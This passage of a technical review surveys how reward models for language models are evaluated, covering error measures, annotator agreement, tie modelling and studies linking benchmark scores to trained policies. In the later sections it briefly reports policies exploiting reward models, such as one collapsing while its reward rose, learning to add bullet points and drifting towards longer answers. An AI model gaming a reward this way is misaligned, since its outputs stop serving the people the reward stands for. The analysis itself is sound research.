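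¼ · √(C · ε²),

where ε² is the mean squared error on the starting model's responses. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is 0.125. The bound describes the worst case for a given error and coverage, so a particular reward model may do much better, but squared error alone can't show that it will.

### Pairwise and squared error in best-of-N theory

Huang and colleagues also conclude that best-of-N is not the best way to use a reward model. Its performance eventually falls as N grows, and even with the best N, its regret can be higher than the lowest achievable. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, trace this second conclusion to the choice of measures. They replace expected utility with win rate, the probability that a policy's response beats one from the starting model (with ties counting half), and squared error with a pairwise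 error.

The pairwise error is the absolute difference between a pair's utility score and its reward score, averaged over pairs. Each score is 1 if the first response is better by that measure, 1/2 if the two are equal and 0 if the first is worse. A reversal therefore counts as an error of 1, and a tie in utility or reward but not both counts as an error of 1/2. If no utilities tie, the pairwise error is one minus half-credit accuracy.

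With this error, ε_pw, the win-rate regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + (a term for good responses that N samples may miss).

The first term grows with N because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely, which can multiply disagreements by N. The second term shrinks as N grows. Sriraman and Block prove that no other method can improve on this worst case by more than the logarithmic factor, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal for win rate. They also propose picking at random from the top 1/M of the samples, for a fixed M, which stops the first term from growing with N.

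The guarantee is weak at ordinary accuracies. With 90% accuracy and no ties, ε_pw is 0.1 and the first term is about 0.23 × N, leaving out the unstated constant. At N = 5 this exceeds 1, the largest possible regret. In the Gaussian model, a reward model with the same accuracy keeps 95% of the possible utility gain at any N. The results differ because of where the errors fall, which ε_pw doesn't measure.

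Ties in utility weaken it further, because pairwise error, like three-valued accuracy, can favour a constant reward over a perfect ranking. On the Wimbledon prompt, a constant reward has an error of 6/28 = 21%, while a perfect ranking without ties has an error of 8/28 = 29%.

A reward model can have low pairwise error and high squared error, or the reverse. If the reward is utility multiplied by 100, the pairwise error is zero but the squared error can be very large. Sriraman and Block show the reverse with a set of responses in which a few are excellent and the rest are almost equally poor, adding small random errors to the rewards. For example, if 10% of responses have utility 1, the others have utilities between 0 and 0.005, and the noise is plus or minus 0.01, then the mean squared error is only 0.0001, but the reward model reverses about 20% of pairs. Weighted accuracy would still be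 99.8%, because every reversal is between two poor responses whose utilities differ by at most 0.005.

Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error does not limit the loss of expected utility when utility is unbounded. A reward model can fail to separate a small group of worthless responses from extremely valuable ones. This affects few pairs, but the utility lost from each confusion can be arbitrarily large.

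They argue that win rate is often the more natural goal, since the utilities behind people's choices may have no meaning beyond their order. That is a fair objection to expected utility when comparisons are the only evidence. But win rate, like accuracy, ignores the size of the differences. A policy that is slightly better than a baseline on 90% of prompts and disastrous on the other 10% has a win rate of 90%.

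## Getting utility labels from people

For most prompts, the only evidence about utility is what people prefer. Evaluators usually have one person choose between two responses, and treat the chosen response as better. The measured accuracy is then how often the reward model agrees with these labels, which can differ greatly from how often it agrees with utility.

### The ceiling set by label noise

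Suppose that no two responses are equally good, that a label picks the better one with probability p, and that the reward model does so with probability a. If their errors are independent, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p).

With a = 95% and p = 75%, measured accuracy is 72.5%. A perfect reward model would score only 75%. Noise also shrinks the differences between models, since each point of real accuracy adds only 2p − 1 points to the score. A model with a real accuracy of 85% would score 67.5%, five points behind the first model instead of ten.

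An evaluator who knows p can solve the formula for a, but the answer depends heavily on the independence assumption. Reward models learn from human labels, so they may have learned the labellers' mistakes, such as favouring long answers. If p = 75%, a model that copied every mistake would score 100% with a real accuracy of 75%. If nothing is known about how the errors overlap, a measured accuracy of 72.5% at the same p is compatible with any real accuracy from 47.5% to 97.5%.

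Errors also overlap because some pairs are hard for everyone. Suppose labels are always right on half the pairs and right 50% of the time on the other half, while the reward model is right on 100% of the first half and 90% of the second. The model agrees with the labels on 75% of all pairs. The average p is also 75%, so the formula gives the model an accuracy of 100%, although its real accuracy is 95%.

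### How often people agree

An evaluator can estimate p, which can't be observed directly, from how often two labels for the same pair agree. If each label is independently right with probability p, the two agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so an agreement rate of 68% implies that p = 80%.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Other papers report agreement between different people. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, compared with a range of 60% to 75% that the paper cites. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators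 of image pairs agreed with one another 83.8% of the time.

| Labels compared | Agreement | Implied p |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, first answer "slightly better" | 58.6% | 71% |
| Same person, all pairs | 68.0% | 80% |
| Same person, first answer "much better" | 73.9% | 85% |
| Different people, *TaP* | about 80% | 89% |
| Different people, image pairs | 83.8% | 91% |

The ceiling for a reward model is p, which is higher than the agreement rate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports an accuracy of 72.8% for its own reward model on "much better" pairs. That looks like the most anyone could achieve when people repeat such choices only 73.9% of the time, but the implied ceiling is about 85%. (The repeat rate rests on 46 comparisons, so it could easily be off by ten points.)

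The implied values of p are rough, and most of the likely errors make them too high. Labellers who share a mistake agree without being right. Language models used as annotators do this too, and those that *TaP* tested agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Variation in difficulty between pairs also inflates the estimate. The agreement figure for images leaves out every pair on which either annotator chose a tie. With ties counted as a third label, Fleiss' kappa for the three annotators was 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

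### Errors on close pairs

People make more mistakes when two responses are similar in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a perfect reward model agrees with a single label 62% of the time when the utility gap is 0.5, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Sun and colleagues calculate the average agreement for two responses sampled from the same language model, assuming utilities are normally distributed. It is 67.5% if the standard deviation of utility is 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale and 77.8% if it is 2.

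They then ask when agreement with labels guarantees agreement with utility, which they call order consistency. They assume that every response has a fixed utility and that a label is right with probability ξ(|Δu|), where ξ is at least 1/2 and rises with the size of the utility gap. The guarantee also needs two conditions, for some small ε (below 0.15), δ and κ:

- The reward model agrees with the labels on at least 1 − δε of pairs.
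- On all but a share κ of pairs, labels are right with probability at least √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε.

The reward model then agrees with utility on at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the reward model must match 99.5% of labels and the labels must be at least 97.3% reliable to guarantee agreement on at least 70% minus κ of pairs. No dataset in the table comes close to meeting these conditions. A simpler argument gives a better bound. A reward model can be wrong about utility only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, so its accuracy against utility is at least (measured accuracy) + p − 1. In the same example with κ = 0, this bound is 96.8%.

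The assumption about ξ is more useful than the bound. If labels are right more often than not at every gap, no reward model can have a higher expected score than a perfect one. Misranking a pair lowers the expected score by 2ξ − 1, which under Bradley-Terry is roughly half the utility gap when the gap is small. Noisy labels therefore turn plain accuracy into a kind of weighted accuracy. For example, a model loses 0.4 percentage points if it misranks 10% of pairs, all so close that their labels are right 52% of the time. A model that misranks only 5% of pairs, all with labels that are right 95% of the time, loses 4.5 points and scores lower, even though its real accuracy is higher.

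But ξ depends only on the size of the gap, so it can't account for systematic bias. If most labellers choose a long answer over a slightly better short one, a reward model that favours length can outscore a perfect one, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't correct this.

Independent noise in ratings adds the same amount, its variance, to every reward model's squared error, so it doesn't change their ranking. Noise doesn't limit how well calibrated a reward model can be, because calibration compares reward gaps with the choices people actually make, including their mistakes. In weighted accuracy, noisy ratings give some weight to pairs with equal utility. Noise affects specificity the most, because measuring it requires pairs that are known to have equal utility.

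### Three reasons for a split vote

If 60 out of 100 people choose response a over response b, the correct label depends on why. The responses may be equally good, with people leaning slightly towards whichever appears first, in which case the correct label is a tie. If everyone would prefer a on reflection but 40 people misread something, the label should be a. Or 60 people may really want a and 40 really want b, in which case the label depends on how one combines different people's utilities.

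The votes are the same in all three cases, so a forced choice loses the information needed to measure specificity. Treating every even split as a tie doesn't recover it, because some even splits come from people with strong, opposing preferences.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study this problem for language models that grade other models' outputs. They call a rating indeterminate when a person could reasonably give more than one answer. The first version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes how ratings arise in three steps. Each person has a stable set of answers that they would accept after careful thought. Inattention can change that set, and the forced choice then picks one answer from it. For each item,

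O = F(Eθ*),

where θ* is the distribution of stable sets across people, E contains the probabilities of error, F the probabilities of picking each answer from a set, and O is the distribution of the choices that the evaluator sees. The paper proves that even without errors, O determines θ* only if every possible set has its own answer option. A choice between a and b has two options but three possible sets: a, b, or both. Adding "either" as an option solves the problem.

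A ranking of models used as judges can reverse depending on how many people would also have accepted an answer they didn't choose. One dataset of online comments did not distinguish "not toxic" from "hard to say", so Guerdan and colleagues varied the assumed share of people in this combined group who would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed a share of zero, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same filtering decisions as people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. At 40%, the figures were 42% and 100%, although the human choices were the same. In the final version of the paper, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected with the usual validation methods performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using sets of acceptable answers.

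Asking people for every acceptable answer doesn't remove noise, though. When two annotators did this for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use personal preferences, their sets matched exactly in 62.0% of 400 situations.

Asking the same person the same question again helps separate the causes. People with settled tastes would repeat their choices every time, so the 68% repeat rate shows that a good part of the noise comes from error or near-indifference. People also have real disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs on which annotators split and found that they often wanted different lengths or formats, had different tastes in creative work, or disagreed about whether and how a model should refuse.

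### Recording ties and strength of preference

The simplest remedy is to let people answer "about the same". In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgments kept after quality checks (18%) were ties. But in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who chose ties more often agreed less with the consensus. A tie can mean that two things are equal or that the judge can't perceive the difference, as *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) points out.

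How the evaluator stores ties also matters. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a common convention that counts each tie as half a win for both sides. Under this convention, 100 ties look the same as 50 wins for each side, so the evaluator loses the information that the tie option provided.

Two classical extensions of Bradley-Terry treat a tie as a third outcome. In the Rao-Kupper model (1967), a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference falls within a threshold τ:

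P(a chosen) = σ(Δu − τ) and P(b chosen) = σ(−Δu − τ), where Δu = u(a) − u(b).

The remaining probability goes to a tie. In the Davidson model (1970), the probabilities of a, b and a tie are proportional to

e^(u(a)), e^(u(b)) and ν · e^((u(a) + u(b))/2),

where ν sets how common ties are. The table compares the models when both predict 50% ties for equal utilities (τ = 1.10, ν = 2).

| Utility gap | Ties, Rao-Kupper | Ties, Davidson | Correct when not a tie, Rao-Kupper | Correct when not a tie, Davidson |
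|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| 2 | 25% | 39% | 94% | 88% |
| 4 | 5% | 21% | 99% | 98% |

The effect of discarding ties depends on the model. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that the Davidson model first determines whether there is a tie and then follows ordinary Bradley-Terry, so the remaining labels still fit the Bradley-Terry formula. The Rao-Kupper model doesn't separate these two steps. Its threshold filters out the uncertain choices, so fitting Bradley-Terry to the rest would give an estimated gap of 2.8 instead of 2.

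A tie label doesn't guarantee equal utility in either model. Suppose 40% of pairs have equal utility, the others have a utility gap of 2, and labels follow the Rao-Kupper model above. Then only 58% of the pairs labeled as ties have equal utility. A two-level reward model with perfect discriminative ability and specificity would have a measured specificity of 58%, because it correctly gives different rewards within the other 42% of these pairs.

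Labels can also record how strong a preference is. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, divide the range of reward differences into bands, one for each answer from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", with "about equal" in the middle. If ζ and ζ′ are the lower and upper edges of a band and Δr is the reward difference, the probability of that answer is

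σ(ζ′ − Δr) − σ(ζ − Δr).

With only three bands and symmetric edges, this method is the Rao-Kupper model. Training fits the edges together with the rewards, so developers don't have to decide in advance how much wider the reward gap should be for "significantly better" than for "slightly better". On 448 test pairs with seven possible answers, the method predicted the exact answer 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. The best results from fitting band edges to already trained reward models were 16.1% exact and 48.7% within one step.

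The gains in ordinary accuracy were less consistent. With a Llama base model, the symmetric version averaged 84.3% on RewardBench, against 80.2% for the best of three older methods, but with a Mistral base it scored 77.9% against 80.0%. Afsharrad and colleagues report that the average reward gap on misranked pairs was 0.50, compared with 3.83 under ordinary Bradley-Terry training. This is weak evidence that the mistakes were milder, because dividing all the rewards by eight would shrink the gap by a similar amount.

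The strength labels are useful to evaluators even without the model. "Much better" choices were more repeatable than "slightly better" ones, so evaluators can report accuracy separately for each to see how much of a low score comes from unreliable labels.

### More labels per pair and checkable answers

Collecting several labels per pair raises the ceiling if the labellers err independently. With p = 75%, a majority of three is right 84% of the time, a majority of five 90% and a majority of nine 95%. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, moving from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried. One rating with the missing answer option added did as well as three ratings without it.

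Adding votes helps much less on close pairs. If a single label is right 52.5% of the time, a majority of nine is right only 56% of the time, and it takes about 1,500 votes to distinguish 52.5% from an even split. So no realistic number of forced choices can establish that two responses are equal.

A small number of votes can also make a random choice look like a clear preference. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) cleaned HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot comparisons, by asking GPT-4 to judge each pair four times and discarding pairs as "vague" if the verdicts split two against two. If GPT-4 had judged a pair by coin toss, its verdicts would have split evenly only 37.5% of the time, so the pair would have passed this filter 62.5% of the time.

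A stricter filter gives cleaner labels but makes the test easier. *HPSv3* (2025) collected 9 to 19 judgments for each image pair and trained only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%. A test set built this way would have a high accuracy ceiling, but it would leave out close calls, ties and real disagreements. An evaluator can instead keep the share of votes for each response, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does. However, one of that study's source datasets had only one label for most comparisons, so the study could use only the small remainder.

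Prompts with checkable answers avoid most of these problems. If a prompt has a known list of right answers, as in the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, the evaluator knows which pairs tie without asking anyone, and p is close to 100%. But developers need reward models mainly for prompts without such a list.

### Whose utility the labels measure

When people really disagree, u(x, y) has to combine their utilities, usually by averaging them, and comparisons don't generally measure that average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the labeller was. It proves that Bradley-Terry training on pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the others.

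Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US government aid for low-income students. Suppose including this information adds 10 units of utility for each of the 20% of students who need it and reduces utility by one unit for each of the other 80%. The average utility is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so a reward model that tracks average utility would favour the response with the information over the one without it, but would agree with only 20% of the labels on that pair.

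Borda count and average utility rank responses the same way if individual deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, as with ordinary random noise. But Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, in general, no algorithm can recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a choice doesn't show how strongly the person prefers one response to the other.

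The case for average utility is strongest when a language model can't tell who is asking, because it then has to choose one way of answering for everybody. Unlike a vote count, the average takes account of a minority's urgent needs. But averaging requires a common scale for different people's utilities. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators' mean scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Averaging such ratings gives more influence to people who use the ends of the scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

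An average also hides whose preferences a response meets. A score of 5 could mean that everyone gets 5, or that half get 10 and half get 0. This can matter in HH-RLHF, where some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, while one trained on both kinds did so 25.1% of the time. They also trained reward models to predict a range of utilities for each response instead of one number. Ranking responses by the bottom of that range reduced the rate for one such model from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

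An evaluator can also define utility for a particular user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which one response meets a user's own criteria and the other avoids them. The best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 75.94% in its strongest subject area without seeing the user's profile. Some of that success may come from general quality, since human checkers also rated the rejected responses 0.3 to 0.7 points lower out of 5 on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. If a pooled dataset records who gave each label, an evaluator can report accuracy for each group of labellers as well as overall, which would at least reveal a case like the Pell Grant.

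## Checking the score against the policies it produces

A measure of reward models is useful if it predicts which of them produce good policies. To test this, researchers score many reward models with the measure, optimise the same starting policy with each one, and check whether the higher-scoring reward models led to better policies. Many researchers report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the ranking of the reward models by score matches the ranking of the policies by quality, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

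The test needs a standard for judging the policies. Researchers have used human votes, tasks with checkable answers, and gold reward models, which stand in for true utility. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a set-up that Gao and colleagues introduced, in which a large gold model labels the training data for smaller reward models. A gold model can score millions of responses cheaply, but it is more similar to the reward models being tested than people are.

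### Ten reward models, each serving as gold

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the gold model and tested the other nine against it, which gave 90 combinations. They measured accuracy as agreement with the gold model on the response pairs in RewardBench, so human labelling errors don't affect it.

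The starting policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the prompts were RewardBench's 2,733 distinct prompts. The policy was optimised in two ways, by best-of-1,280 sampling and by PPO without a KL penalty. The outcome measure was

(U(policy from tested model) − U(start)) / (U(policy from gold) − U(start)),

where U is a policy's average gold reward. A value of 1 means that using the imperfect reward model cost nothing, 0 means that the policy gained nothing, and a negative value means that it got worse.

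| How well accuracy predicted the outcome | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate model | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row shows how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate reward model. The pick scores 1 if its policy is the best of the nine, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. Picking at random would average 0.31, so picking by accuracy helps, but the most accurate model often doesn't produce the best policy.

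Accuracy can't fully determine the outcome even in this simple setting. If model A has 80% accuracy with B as the gold model, then B has 80% accuracy with A as the gold model. But training on A and judging by B can go well when the reverse goes badly. Wen and colleagues found no obvious symmetry in their outcomes, which took more extreme values under PPO than under best-of-N.

The design also makes the reward models unusually alike. They share a base model and training prompts, and differ mainly in how noisy their training labels were. In an appendix that uses only best-of-N, accuracy predicted the outcome much less well when the reward models differed in amount of training data than when they differed in base model, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. This may be because the models in the data experiment were too similar to tell apart.

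Another appendix repeats the PPO experiment with several KL penalties. The Spearman correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.10. A moderate penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which should make the outcome more predictable. But the main experiment, which used the same reward models and no penalty, gave 0.61 rather than 0.48, so a difference of 0.1 in these correlations may mean little.

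### Choosing the test pairs

Razin and colleagues object to benchmarks because the reward model scores only the policy's own responses during training. To test how much this matters, Wen and colleagues built test sets from the responses of four models and measured how well accuracy on each correlated with policy performance. For PPO, responses from the policy's own model gave the highest correlation, at 0.65 against 0.53 to 0.60 for the others. For best-of-N they gave the lowest, at 0.64 against 0.68 to 0.70. RewardBench's original mixture of responses gave a higher correlation than all four for best-of-N and the second highest for PPO. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to sample from the policy to get a useful accuracy figure, at least when the reward models differ mainly in label noise.

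The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. A further test ranked responses by gold reward and drew the better and worse response of each pair from chosen parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs combined a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N, and a top response with a middling one for PPO. This is probably because PPO pushes the policy further, until most of its responses are good and the reward model mainly has to distinguish between good responses.

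Errors in ranking the best responses can matter more than errors in ranking the worst. Suppose utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reward model matches it except that it reverses the order of the best 10% of responses, and another reverses the worst 10% instead. Each misranks a pair only if both responses fall in its reversed tenth, which happens for 1% of pairs, so both models are 99% accurate. With best-of-100, the model that is wrong at the bottom picks responses with an average utility of 0.99, which is as good as perfect selection. The model that is wrong at the top gets 0.91, and with best-of-1,000 it drops to 0.90. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analysed both kinds of error and found that mistakes at the top can look acceptable while the policy stays near its starting point, but that the policy's win rate collapses as it moves further away.

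Top responses are also hard to label because they tend to be close in utility, and people's choices on very close pairs are little better than chance. A test set built for PPO therefore needs more votes per pair, or prompts with checkable answers.

Test prompts should match the intended use, especially for best-of-N. In Wen's experiments, the best-of-N outcome on code had a correlation of 0.72 with accuracy on code prompts and 0.46 with accuracy on mathematics prompts. For the outcome on mathematics, the correlation was 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics and no higher than 0.35 with accuracy on any other category. The pattern was less clear for PPO. The PPO outcome on mathematics had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy on mathematics and 0.31 with accuracy on safety prompts, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes how the policy answers the others. As GPT-4o reworded a growing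 share of the test prompts, the correlation fell steadily for PPO and was less affected for best-of-N.

An evaluator with a fixed number of responses can also use fewer prompts with more responses each. A thousand responses make 500 pairs if each prompt has two, but 2,000 pairs if each has five. Wen and colleagues found that adding responses per prompt generally worked better than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. With the number of prompts fixed, going from two responses to five raised the Spearman correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the variation between random draws of the two-response test set.

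Extra responses also need extra labels. In a simulation with noisy labellers and a fixed number of comparisons, using more responses per prompt still helped best-of-N, with quickly diminishing returns, but made no significant difference for PPO. A few responses per prompt therefore seem a reasonable compromise for best-of-N. For PPO, the labelling budget is probably better spent on finding good responses to compare.

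The choice of formula made surprisingly little difference. With five responses per prompt, accuracy and seven other measures of agreement all predicted the outcome with a Spearman correlation between 0.65 and 0.69. Pearson correlation, which uses the size of the rewards, did no better than measures that use only their order. This may hold only for reward models that differ in random label noise, since under the Gaussian model accuracy already determines the size of the errors.

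Expected calibration error was the exception, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) reports that the best-calibrated models on RewardBench 2 also tend to be accurate. This is consistent with the low correlations, because the paper compared calibration with benchmark scores, not with policies. Good training may improve both calibration and accuracy without calibration helping to predict how policies perform.

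### RewardBench 2 for selection and training

Malik and colleagues tested their benchmark on far more varied reward models. For best-of-N, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned descendant of Llama 3.1 8B, and let each of 113 reward models pick one. The prompts came from seven existing benchmarks covering mathematics, code, factual recall, instruction following, reasoning and chat. Average RewardBench 2 score and average performance had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. If the reward models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.82 to 0.91. (They weren't quite, since many came from the same few base models and datasets.)

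Factuality was the most predictive part of the benchmark. The mathematics part strongly predicted performance on mathematics and code, which is another reason to match the test prompts to the intended use. The Ties subset predicted less well. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the choice of tasks, none of which directly tests the skill that Ties measures. The weaker result would also be expected in principle, because best-of-N gains nothing from giving equally good answers similar scores.

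The PPO results look very different. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models and averaged its performance over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. The lowest-scoring reward models produced weaker policies, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored about the same. These policies came close to the 60.3 of a comparison model trained on the same preference data with DPO, a method that learns directly from pairs of responses.

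One possible reason is that the policy, rather than the reward model, had become the bottleneck. The protocol may also have hidden some differences between reward models, because it kept the best intermediate checkpoint across various training settings. A reward model that improves the policy for a while and then ruins it would look as good as one that never does.

The plateau held only for reward models that suited the policy. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, even though that model and the Tulu policy share a base model. Some of the highest-scoring reward models on the benchmark didn't improve the policy. Performance also fell, though less, when the reward model had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The resulting advice is to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model instead of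 downloading the finished model. The experiment doesn't explain why lineage matters so much, and an accuracy score computed without reference to the policy can't explain it either.

### Human votes on the trained models

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge policies trained using nine popular reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response a reward model scored highest became the "chosen" response, and one from a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" response. They then trained a policy on each reward model's pairs with DPO, so the reward model never scored anything the policy wrote during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on these policies and a few unmodified models.

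The study compared 12 measures across 12 kinds of prompt. Plain pairwise accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes, excluding ties, predicted the ratings best, with a Pearson correlation of up to 0.77. Judging each reward model by its weakest categories of prompt, instead of its average, raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any category in which the reward model is weak. The idea is plausible, but a difference of 0.03 over nine models is hardly evidence for it.

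The table shows two of the measures from LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* on the harder prompts. The third column shows how well a reward model's ranking of 20 language models matches people's ranking.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Spearman correlation with people's ranking of models | Rating of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
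| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The untrained policy had a rating of 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. Skywork Gemma ranked the 20 language models better than any other reward model in the table, but it was the least accurate on individual pairs, and the policy trained with it did poorly. Errors on single pairs average out when comparing whole models over thousands of prompts, but in training the policy learns from each pair. LMArena therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training, and correlation between rankings to choose an automatic judge of language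 models.

With only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. In the table, accuracy and rating have a correlation of 0.71, which falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models. The finding may well be right, but it depends heavily on one family of reward models, some of whose developers also worked on the benchmark.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Reward models | Use | Standard of quality | Correlation with the test score |
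|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | best-of-1,280 | gold reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | gold reward model | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | best-of-16 | seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | nine tasks | plateau |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | human votes | 0.77 |

The results of best-of-N selection are easier to predict than those of PPO training, because the policy stays fixed and only the reward model's ranking of its responses matters. PPO changes the policy, so the reward model has to score responses that didn't exist when the evaluator tested it. The result also depends on the scale of the rewards and the details of the algorithm.

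The range of reward models tested matters at least as much. If a test score has a correlation of 0.87 with performance over a wide range of models, and the scatter around the trend is even, the correlation falls to about 0.5 among models whose scores have a third of the spread. This probably explains the surprising negative correlation that Frick and colleagues found between scores on the original RewardBench and human ratings. They had picked their nine reward models from among the high scorers on that benchmark, so the scores varied little.

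Scores also predict best when the test resembles the outcome. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human votes predicted later human votes better than accuracy on problems with checkable answers did. When they adjusted the ratings for style, such as length and formatting, this advantage shrank slightly. A gold reward model makes the test resemble the outcome even more closely, since the same model labels the correct answers in the test and grades the policies.

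The correlations can be much weaker in less familiar settings, such as personalisation. Ma and colleagues ranked reward models by how well they served individual users' preferences and compared the ranking with the performance of the resulting policies. Their benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, and two older personalised benchmarks correlated less well. The published values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, and with so few models, correlations of this size easily arise by chance.

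Reward models with nearly equal accuracy can also produce policies that turn out very differently. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two language models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B as judge kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising. The paper also measured how often a correct verdict rested on the wrong reasons, such as preferring a consoling reply because it used bullet points. On one benchmark the rate was 59% for RRM-32B and 40% for Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and compared the judges' reasons with them, so these rates depend on its judgment. Still, wrong reasons could plausibly have contributed to the collapse, because a policy can learn to add bullet points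 without becoming more consoling.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly reports that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy. A reward model with 7 billion parameters encouraged longer and longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept length stable.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Accuracy treats every misranked pair as equally bad for the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that in policy-gradient training some misranked pairs do no harm and some even help. Their argument starts from how fast training raises a response's logit, the number that the policy converts into a probability. If responses don't share any features, the rate is

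π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the response's current probability and V is the policy's average reward for the prompt.

Two kinds of reward error are therefore usually harmless. A response with a reward below V becomes less probable during training, so it usually doesn't matter whether its reward is slightly too low or much too low. And a wrong reward for a response that the policy almost never writes has little effect. Shang and colleagues prove this for any fixed length of training, if the response is improbable enough at the start. The required probability shrinks rapidly as training gets longer, so a very rare response with an enormous reward can still eventually cause problems.

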